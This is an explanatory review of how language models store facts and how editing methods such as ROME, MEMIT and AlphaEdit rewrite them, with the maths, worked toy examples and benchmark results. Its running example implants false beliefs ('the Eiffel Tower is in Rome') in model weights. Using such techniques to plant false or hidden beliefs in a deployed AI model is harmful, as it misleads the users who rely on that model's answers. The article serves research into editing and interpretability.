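# Editing facts in large language models: one-directional edits and installed false beliefs

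## How language models store and recall facts

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It is trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, after which it can complete sentences about capitals, physicists and films with the right names. Model editing means changing a trained model's answer about one fact without retraining it or changing its other answers. In the standard example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris" before the edit. After a small change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), it completes the same words with "Rome", and may go on to place the tower near St Peter's Basilica.

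A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome gives much the same answer as before when asked for the sights of Rome, such as the Colosseum, and it still lists the tower among the sights of Paris. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editing method ROME, acknowledges that its edits are directional, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits. To explain why the edit doesn't carry over to questions about Rome, and to judge whether the model believes the tower is there in any useful sense of the word, we need to know what happens inside the model between the words "Eiffel Tower" and the word "Paris".

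### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From these vectors it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce longer text, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again.

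Training adjusts the model's weights, passage by passage, so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. Nobody enters facts one at a time, so if the model has the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the fact is stored as some arrangement of weights that makes "Paris" probable after certain words.

Between input and output the vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the model in many of the early experiments, has 48 of them and 1.5 billion weights. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones, and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that the vector h of a token after layer l is

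h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the feed-forward part. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

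The prediction comes only from the final vector at the last token. In the Eiffel Tower prompt that token is "in", so information the weights supply at "Tower" can affect the prediction only if attention carries it to "in". Attention runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, so what the layers add at "Tower" cannot depend on the words "is located in", which specify the fact being requested.

### Facts as triples

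Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A test prompt normally gives the subject and relation, and the model has to produce the object. Most of the evidence about where models store facts therefore comes from tests that go from subject to object.

Every relation has a converse, the same relation read from object to subject. The converse of "child of" is "parent of". If *a* stands in relation R to *b*, it follows by logic alone that *b* stands in the converse relation to *a*, so anyone who accepts that Tom is Anna's child but denies that Anna is Tom's parent has contradicted themselves. Conditionals also have converses, but a conditional does not entail its converse. "If it is raining, the street is wet" does not imply "if the street is wet, it is raining", since somebody may have washed the street. A model should therefore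 reverse "child of" statements but not conditionals.

A reverse question gives the object of an edited fact and asks for its subject. It tests the edit more clearly when only one subject can be correct. If an edit moves a landmark to Rome, a model that names the Colosseum when asked for a landmark there is still correct, because Rome contains thousands of buildings. But "What is the capital of England?" has only one right answer after an edit that makes Paris the capital of England.

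### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J recall facts, using about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completes correctly. They took the vector at the subject's last token, converted it into a ranking of the vocabulary as if it were the final output, and examined the top-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man" these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark"; for "Joe Montana" they included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject.

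Most of this material comes from the feed-forward layers. Setting a run of ten early feed-forward outputs to zero at that position reduced the share of related words by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent. For the Eiffel Tower, then, the early and middle layers would add Paris at "Tower" along with other attributes, such as France, iron, tourists and perhaps the name of the engineer.

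Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to other tokens, several layers at a time, to find out how the right attribute gets from the subject's vector to the end of the prompt. Blocking the relation words lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent, mainly when the block was in earlier layers. Blocking the subject words lowered it by up to 60 per cent when the block was in the middle and upper layers. The vector at "in" therefore receives information from the relation words before it receives any from the subject. For 68.2 per cent of prompts, at least one attention layer added a vector to the last position whose top-ranked word was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward layers. That word had ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector. Copying the subject's most prominent attribute would therefore give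 a different word, so attention must be selecting by relation. These rankings come from reading intermediate vectors through the output vocabulary, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation, especially in early layers.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) reached a similar view of attention by exchanging the outputs of single components between pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small. Exchanging a late attention layer's output had about one-fifth the effect when both prompts had the same subject, while a shared relation made little difference. The paper also found an early trace of the relation at the end of the prompt, where the first feed-forward layer's output differed between templates such as "X is a citizen of" and "X performs".

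### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

How can a feed-forward layer supply "Paris" when all it receives is a vector for "Tower"? The usual account treats the layer as a memory made of keys and values. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, start from the formula for the layer,

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V,

where x is the incoming vector, K and V are matrices of weights, and f is a simple function that in the common version turns negative numbers into zero. Taken row by row, the formula becomes

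FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Each row kᵢ is a key, and the corresponding row vᵢ is its value. The product of kᵢ and the incoming vector x is large when the two point in a similar direction, and its size determines how much of vᵢ goes into the output.

The algebra holds for any such layer, whatever its weights. To test whether the keys and values have interpretable meanings, the researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 training passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the actual next word of its key's strongest passage in up to 3.5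 per cent of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. In the lower layers, the match rate was close to zero.

A fact is spread across many entries, which the layer blends to produce its output. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 entries in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of examples the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual entry. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example in which a layer merges a "Michael" feature and a "Jordan" feature into one for the basketball player, which then triggers "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". The prompt does not mention basketball, so that information comes from the weights.

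Editing methods use "key" and "value" for larger units. Meng and colleagues treat the whole pattern of activations f(x · Kᵀ) as a single key, and the whole vector that the second matrix produces from it as a single value. For example, the key for the Eiffel Tower is the pattern that its name triggers in a given layer, and the value is the set of attributes that the layer outputs in response.

### Causal tracing

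An experiment called causal tracing tied this account to particular places in the model. Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle".

In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenters save every internal vector. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject tokens, enough to wreck the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show a Space Needle prompt for which the noise takes the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The last run repeats the corrupted one, except that at one chosen token and layer the experimenters put the saved clean vector back. The measure of interest, the indirect effect, is the recovery this produces:

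indirect effect = P(right answer, corrupted with one vector restored) − P(right answer, corrupted).

A large effect means that the restored vector carried information the answer needs.

On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction, also had strong effects, as expected, because the answer has to be there by then. The strong effect at the end of the subject's name was the new finding. When Meng and colleagues restored only the feed-forward contributions there, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also froze the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values and repeated the restoration. Clean vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so those vectors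 must affect the prediction through the feed-forward layers above them. They proposed that middle feed-forward layers recall a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

Tests on newer models have supported the location better than the mechanism. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models fitted the original account, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention at the last subject token mattered more than the feed-forward layers. That finding depends somewhat on the method, because freezing those attention layers barely reduced the effect. The evidence for attention comes from a harsher intervention that sets their outputs to zero. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites in every language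 model tested, early layers at the entity's tokens and later layers at the last token, with attention and feed-forward parts active at both.

The evidence that a single layer holds the fact is weaker still. Experimenters usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined a model that fills in masked tokens and again found the effect on the subject tokens, but no single feed-forward layer contributed more than about 0.03. The first attention layer alone gave 0.238, and the next eight feed-forward layers gave 0.781. Together they gave 0.943.

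In GPT-J, tracing results barely help predict whether an edit will succeed. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that the model completes correctly and compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8. One plausible reason is that layers add their outputs to a running sum, so a strong enough new value can outweigh the old attribute even if other layers supplied it. Tracing shows where information passes during recall, but an edit can succeed without removing that information from its source.

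### How researchers score an edit

Three measures recur in nearly every editing study. Applied to the Eiffel Tower edit, they look like this:

| Measure | Example prompt | Answer that counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The Eiffel Tower is located in" | Rome |
| Generalisation | "The city where you can visit the Eiffel Tower is" | Rome |
| Locality | "The Louvre is located in" | Paris, as before |

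Efficacy means that the edit works on its own prompt, generalisation that it works on paraphrases, and locality (also called specificity) that unrelated facts stay as they were. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, to measure all three. An edit passes CounterFact's efficacy test if the new object is now more probable than the old one. This standard is lenient, since unedited GPT-2 XL already meets it for 22.2 per cent of the false statements. To test locality, they used prompts about subjects closely related to the edited one. For instance, after an edit that makes Pierre Curie's field medicine, a prompt about the physicist Robert Millikan should not produce medicine too.

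An editing method can score well on some measures and badly on another. Ordinary further training of GPT-J on the false statements scored 100 per cent on efficacy and 96.6 per cent on generalisation, but only 10.3 per cent on locality, because the model now gave the new answer for most of the neighbours as well.

None of the three measures includes a prompt that gives the new object and asks for the subject, and the paraphrases keep the exact wording of the subject. An editing method could therefore score perfectly without changing the model's answer to any reverse question.

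### What "belief" means for a language model

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it at the time. Researchers disagree about whether a language model can do this. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems seem more human than they are, and argued that a bare language model does not really know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. They note that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains, and argue that a text predictor might also track the truth in order to predict better. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model does. They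 say a belief-like internal representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output.

Research on editing can proceed without settling this. Experiments can test what an editor needs to know, which is whether a model merely repeats an inserted sentence or also relies on it elsewhere. "Belief" is therefore used here as an operational term for a stable tendency to answer, reason and act as if a claim were true. Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" in a similar way in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a graded measure, belief depth, which combines tests of behaviour with inspection of the model's internal state.

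Some apparent successes already fail the behavioural part of the definition. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept false facts supplied in their prompts. They accepted these facts more readily than a model without that training given the same kind of prompt, but did not maintain the belief when the other party to the conversation kept pushing back. The Eiffel Tower edit also fails, because the model's answer about the tower's location changes with the wording of the question.

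Beckmann distinguishes between occurrent and dispositional beliefs. An occurrent belief is active at a given moment, and in a model it would correspond to something in the activations while a prompt is running. A dispositional belief persists even when it isn't active, like a person's knowledge of their own address, and would correspond to associations in the weights. Beckmann offers this mapping as a suggestion for further work. If it is right, editing the weights changes a disposition, and working out what the model believes includes finding which prompts trigger that disposition.

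## How an edit rewrites one fact in the weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer, by default layer 6 in GPT-J. This matrix, W, is the second of the layer's two. It maps the key k that a subject's name triggers to a value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. To make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the edit needs a key that identifies the tower, a value that makes the model answer "Rome", and a change to W that maps the key to that value while affecting other subjects as little as possible.

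### Choosing the key and the value

The key is the pattern of activations inside the layer at the last token of the subject's name, here "Tower". This pattern varies somewhat with the text in front of the name. Meng and colleagues therefore had the model generate 50 random snippets of two to ten tokens, put each one before the name and averaged the resulting keys:

k* = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s).

Here, s is the subject, xⱼ is the j-th snippet, N is the number of snippets, and k(·) is the activation pattern at the last subject token. Because the relation words come after the name, the key represents the tower in general, and the value has to encode the particular fact about it.

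The value comes from a search. The weights stay frozen while an optimiser treats the layer's output at "Tower" as a free vector z and adjusts it in small steps to reduce the loss

L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(o* | xⱼ + p) + KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) ).

In this formula, p is the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", o* is the new object "Rome", P gives the original model's probabilities, and P_z gives its probabilities when z replaces the layer's output. The first term is small when "Rome" is probable after every snippet. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Its prompt p′ has the form "Eiffel Tower is a", so it penalises any z that changes the model's predictions about what kind of thing the tower is. The vector with the lowest loss becomes v*.

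The search for v* favors vectors that make the model produce "Rome" after one prompt. It doesn't require v* to resemble the value that ordinary training would have given a landmark that was actually in Rome.

### Inserting the pair

W also has to go on serving every other subject. Let K be the matrix whose columns are the keys already in use, and V the matrix of their values. ROME solves a constrained least-squares problem:

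minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*,

where Ŵ is the edited matrix and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The new fact must hold exactly, and the old ones must shift as little as possible. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ and Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The matrix C records which coordinates of the keys tend to be large together. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from the keys that a sample of Wikipedia text produced. The numerator of Λ is the residual, the gap between the wanted value v* and the value W now returns for k*. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the edited matrix maps k* exactly to v*. The change is a column vector times a row vector, which gives a matrix of rank one, hence the method's name.

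The formula follows if W already fits K and V as well as any matrix can. A change Δ = Ŵ − W then adds ‖ΔK‖² to the squared error, so the edit must minimise ‖ΔK‖² while keeping Δk* equal to the residual. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔC = Λk*ᵀ, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, and the constraint fixes Λ.

For any other key k, the edit changes the output by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. The side effects of an edit therefore depend on how much other subjects' keys overlap with the edited key, k*, after C⁻¹ down-weights the directions that many keys share.

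### A worked example with two dimensions

Suppose keys and values have only two coordinates. The first coordinate of a value pushes the model towards "Paris" and the second towards "Rome". The layer stores facts about three subjects, and W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so it maps all three subjects' keys to values that push towards "Paris".

| Subject | Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
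|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Louvre | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Notre-Dame | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |

The tower's target value is v* = (0, 1), so the residual is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The three keys give C the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then C⁻¹k* = (2/3, −1/3), the denominator of Λ is 2/3, and Λ = (−1.5, 1.5). The change to W has the rows (−1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and adding it to W gives Ŵ the rows (0, 1.5) and (1, −0.5).

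The output for the tower is now exactly "Rome". The outputs for the other two subjects have changed a little, but "Paris" still scores higher than "Rome" for both. An update calculated without C, with the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), would have left the Louvre's output unchanged and moved Notre-Dame's to (1, 1), a tie between the two cities. The total squared change in the other subjects' outputs would have been 2, compared with 1 for ROME.

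A fourth subject, which was not in the sample, has the key (1, 0.1). The edit changes its value from (1.1, 0) to (0.15, 0.95), so the model places it in Rome along with the tower. This is enough for the new object to leak into other subjects' answers. The calculation also contains no key for Rome, which matters for the reverse questions in the next section.

### How well a single edit works

On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues measured 99.9 per cent efficacy and 99.1 per cent generalisation to paraphrases for single ROME edits to GPT-J. Locality, which measures whether facts about neighbouring subjects stay unchanged, fell from 83.0 per cent before any edit to 78.9 per cent. Finetuning with a limit on how far each weight could move gave nearly the same locality (78.6 per cent), but only 47.9 per cent of paraphrases gave the new answer.

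The edit also affects longer passages. After the edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The model made up both details, which have no basis in the inserted fact. MEND, a method that trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes, gave mixed results on the same fact. One continuation put Curie's expertise in medicine, and another had him discovering the neutron with the physicist Henri Becquerel. Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from the constrained finetuning, over 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but found it somewhat less fluent.

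### Whether the edited layer is where the fact was

Meng and colleagues developed ROME partly to test their account of how models store facts. Causal tracing had pointed to the middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject. When they tried edits at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, the edits worked best at that token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18. They took the agreement between the tracing and editing results as evidence that they had found where the facts are stored and how the layer stores them.

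That agreement is between averages, and it disappears for individual facts. Hase and colleagues scored each GPT-J edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before).

They ran edits at nine of the model's 28 layers and compared each edit's score with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer. Tracing alone explained 1.6 per cent of the variance in the score. For many facts, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editors usually change. ROME's score still averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer they edited except the last.

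Hase and colleagues also tested whether location matters more for changes other than overwriting a fact. Using the same facts, they tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, replacing it with whatever the model says when noise hides the subject, and making the model give the true answer despite that noise. Across four editing methods and every version of the task, tracing results never explained more than 3.2 percentage points of the variance in edit success beyond what the choice of layer explained. They added most in the last alternative, which copies the conditions of the tracing experiment. Checks with GPT-2 XL and a second dataset gave similar results, although neither model is larger than 6 billion parameters and all the prompts are short factual completions.

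This weakens ROME as evidence about where facts are stored. If an edit succeeds at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 cannot show that the fact was stored there. The result matters little for ROME as an editing tool, because the default layer and the last subject token both work well on average. It also fits Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any given fact.

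### MEMIT: several layers and thousands of facts

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands together. Its main mathematical change is to drop the demand that the new fact hold exactly. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) puts it, ROME treats the new fact as an equality constraint and MEMIT relaxes this to a least-squares term. Old and new facts then compete in a single sum of squared errors, and the best change to the matrix is

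Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are their residuals. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number λ, typically 15,000, that sets how heavily the old keys count.

In the toy example, setting C₀ equal to the earlier C moves the Eiffel Tower's value from (1, 0) only to (0.6, 0.4), and the model still outputs "Paris". Reducing that weight on the old keys to one-tenth moves the value to about (0.13, 0.87), so the edit succeeds, but it also changes the tower's neighbours more.

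MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first uses a search like ROME's to find the vector that the last subject token should have after layer 8. It then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3. The edit to layer 3 makes up a sixth of the difference between the current vector and the target, the edit to layer 4 makes up a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 makes up the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after each edit because changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next.

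The MEMIT team inserted 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. MEMIT reached 96.7 per cent efficacy and 89.7 per cent on paraphrases. ROME, run 10,000 times in a row, ended at 21.0 per cent efficacy, below the unedited model's 26.4 per cent. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0 per cent before editing, 26.6 per cent after MEMIT and 0.9 per cent after ROME. The MEMIT figure is weaker evidence of locality than it looks, because zsRE draws its unrelated questions from a wide range of subjects, and leakage mostly affects subjects similar to the edited one.

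### AlphaEdit: keeping away from stored keys

MEMIT balances old facts against new ones. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this conflict by allowing only changes that preserve the values returned for stored keys. They collected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀. If a change Δ′ satisfies Δ′K₀ = 0, then (W + Δ′)K₀ = WK₀, so each of those keys returns the same value as before. Such changes lie in what they call the null space of K₀.

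To get there, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are directions in the space of keys. The eigenvalue of each says how much the stored keys use that direction. The method discards the directions that the keys use, puts the remaining ones in a matrix Û and forms the projection P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying any change by P strips out whatever would affect the stored keys. The final update is

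Δ′ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

K_p contains the keys of earlier edits, so that a new edit does not undo them. The identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large changes.

In two dimensions, suppose that only Notre-Dame's key, (1, 1), needs protection. The unused direction is then (1, −1). Ignoring the penalty, the update that moves the tower to Rome has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Notre-Dame stays at exactly (2, 0), but the unprotected Louvre moves to (2, −1), further than under ROME. If the Louvre's key needs protection too, the protected keys span the whole plane and no edit is possible. The same problem is milder in large models. Their eigenvalues are rarely zero, so Fang and colleagues treated every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only the sampled keys and combinations of them.

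After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, AlphaEdit had 98.9 per cent efficacy and 94.2 per cent generalisation, while MEMIT had about 65 per cent on both. But MEMIT reached 98.6 per cent efficacy on GPT-J after as many edits, so the size of AlphaEdit's advantage depends on the model. Even with AlphaEdit's projection, locality in LLaMA3 fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent, so the projection evidently does not protect the keys for all of CounterFact's neighbouring subjects.

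### Methods that leave these weights alone or retrain them

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the alternatives to localised edits by whether they alter the original parameters. Ordinary finetuning alters them by training the model on the new statement. The gradient determines which weights change, and the loss has no term to protect neighbouring facts unless somebody adds one. External-memory methods keep the original weights and store the edits separately. GRACE keeps a list of keys and replacement values at one layer and substitutes a stored value when the incoming activation is close enough to its key. WISE puts edits into a copy of a feed-forward matrix and uses a routing rule to choose between the copy and the original. Both methods limit the damage to unrelated prompts, but a question that does not trigger the memory gets the old answer.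 In-context editing methods, such as IKE, put the new fact in the prompt with worked examples of when to use it. The model can then use the fact as it would other text in the prompt, but the edit is lost when the prompt is removed.

### Single edits that wreck the model

A single ROME edit sometimes broke the model. After one of these "disabling edits", the model repeated one word whatever the prompt, failed at ordinary language tasks and could not be edited further. To find the cause, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, made thousands of separate edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. The suspect edits changed the weights far more than normal edits did. ROME's mathematics did not explain this, so Gupta and colleagues examined the published code.

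The code mixed two kinds of key. The derivation uses the averaged key k* throughout, but in some places the program used the key k° from the bare prompt, without snippets in front:

Δ = (v* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk°).

The denominator is always positive when k* is in both positions. With two different keys it can be close to zero, and the update then becomes very large. In the toy example, if the bare key is (1, 1.9) and the averaged key is still (1, 0), the denominator falls from 2/3 to 1/30, which makes the row that multiplies the residual 20 times as large.

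Gupta and colleagues used the averaged key everywhere in a version they called r-ROME, and its updates were orders of magnitude smaller than the original's. After 5,000 sequential edits, GPT-J had 97.9 per cent efficacy with r-ROME, compared with 62.4 per cent with the original code. Reports of sudden collapse under the original ROME are therefore poor evidence against localised editing in general.

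The repair does not work for every fact. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) applied the same kind of consistent key to the cases that had caused collapse. The models stayed stable but mostly failed to give the new answer, because the test prompts had no snippet in front and so produced a key very different from the averaged one. Adding a snippet to the prompt raised efficacy to 100 per cent in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so the edit was in the weights, but whether it took effect depended on a few meaningless words. Generalisation, however, reached only 17 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 33 per cent in GPT-J.

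### Decay over long sequences of edits

Damage still builds up without the fault. r-ROME scored 80.6 per cent on locality when each of its 5,000 edits went into a fresh copy of GPT-J, and 59.5 per cent when all of them went into the same copy. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that the neighbourhood score fell steadily over 2,000 MEMIT edits made to GPT-J one at a time. The model also lost earlier edits, though just over a third as many as with the original ROME.

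One explanation for the loss of general abilities after repeated edits is distortion of the weight matrices, which stretch their inputs more in some directions than in others. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that general abilities depend on the directions of greatest stretch, and that repeated edits progressively distort them. Filtering out the parts of each update that interfere with these directions preserved the abilities for longer.

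Liu and colleagues analysed how fast the edited matrix can grow. If each edit is computed without accounting for earlier ones, the matrix's worst-case size rises in proportion to the number of edits. Taking earlier keys into account, as AlphaEdit does, slows this to logarithmic growth. In their tests on an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 of 10,000 edits made one by one, but a single batch edit of all 10,000 facts still worked.

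Their remedy takes every key and target value from the original model and keeps a running sum over all past keys, so the matrix after each sequential edit equals the one a single batch edit would have produced. The match is exact for one layer but can drift when edits to lower layers alter the keys above. After 10,000 edits with this method, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer to 91.3 per cent of CounterFact prompts, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed near 70 per cent. However, it gave the new answer to only 49.0 per cent of paraphrased prompts, and locality, which measures whether edits leave other subjects alone, was 8.8 per cent. These scores are stricter than CounterFact's usual comparison of two objects because they require the right answer to be the model's top choice. But locality was already 11.3 per cent after the first 1,000 edits, so the method kept the weights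 stable and the model usable without confining the edits to their subjects.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated and extended the original AlphaEdit experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They applied edits in batches of 100, so 2,000 facts took only 20 updates, which may explain why they saw no failure at that point. The table gives efficacy on CounterFact, in per cent.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
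|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Choosing between the two objects at random would give a score near 50. GPT-J's rebound is hard to reconcile with accumulating damage, and its scores on general language tasks declined only gradually over the same range. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. There is more evidence for Llama3-8B's decline. Its MMLU score also fell, from about 0.6 to 0.1, and after about 5,000 edits it became worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

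AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models after 2,000 edits. Efficacy was 48.9 per cent on Phi-3, hardly above the 46.4 per cent measured before editing, and 45.3 per cent on Gemma-2. AlphaEdit relies on a change in the matrix passing straight through to the residual stream, but Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the stream. The cause of the Phi-3 failure is less certain, because the test set-up gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probabilities even before editing. AlphaEdit did work on Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy was 99.8 per cent and locality fell only from 84.0 to 80.0.

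Fang and colleagues had also reported fluent, consistent passages after editing, but Suresh and Hariharan got incoherent ones. Suresh and Hariharan's scores for the unedited models were also too low, which showed that the text-generation code was partly at fault. Replacing that code corrected the scores for the unedited models but not for the edited ones, so the edits themselves may harm the writing in a way that the probability-based measures don't detect.

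Methods that build their updates from gradients can handle much longer sequences of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared editors over 17,000 to 20,000 facts. MEMIT ended near zero in almost every case. AlphaEdit ranged from 86.1 per cent efficacy on zsRE with Llama-3-8B to zero on every dataset with Mistral-7B. UltraEdit and a refinement of it, StableEdit, stayed above 73 per cent on all four datasets and all three models in the main comparison. Both rescale the vectors used to build each update, using a running average and spread from all earlier edits. Without this step, StableEdit's efficacy on Mistral-7B dropped from 78.9 to 39.1 per cent, the same as the unedited model's score, because the edits had become too weak to have an effect.

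With the rescaling in place, early edits made later ones more successful because they improved the running estimates. After 500,000 edits on WikiBigEdit, StableEdit still had 71 to 75 per cent efficacy, compared with 25 to 39 per cent for the unedited models. Some runs continued to 2 million edits on another dataset. Decay after a few thousand edits therefore depends on the update rule. In *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), penalising drift from the original weights also kept Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 stable through 10,000 edits. All these long runs used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

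### Leakage and damage to related facts

Leakage appears in generated text as well as in locality scores. After MEND made the Pierre Curie edit, GPT-2 XL also described Robert Millikan as working in medicine, with expertise in the immune system. When another method, Knowledge Editor, made the edit, the model also described Millikan as working in medicine, and it repeated the word "medicine" throughout a passage about Curie. After ROME made the edit, the model still described Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before editing.

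Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, proposed that edits also damage the arrangement of related concepts inside a model. Llama models, for instance, arrange the months of the year roughly in a ring. To study such structures in a controlled setting, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 2,048 invented entities, arranged in three different circular orders. Each relation pointed to an entity one to four steps away, clockwise or anticlockwise. The trained model recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts and did about as well on held-out relations that it had to infer from their converses. Its internal vectors also formed rings.

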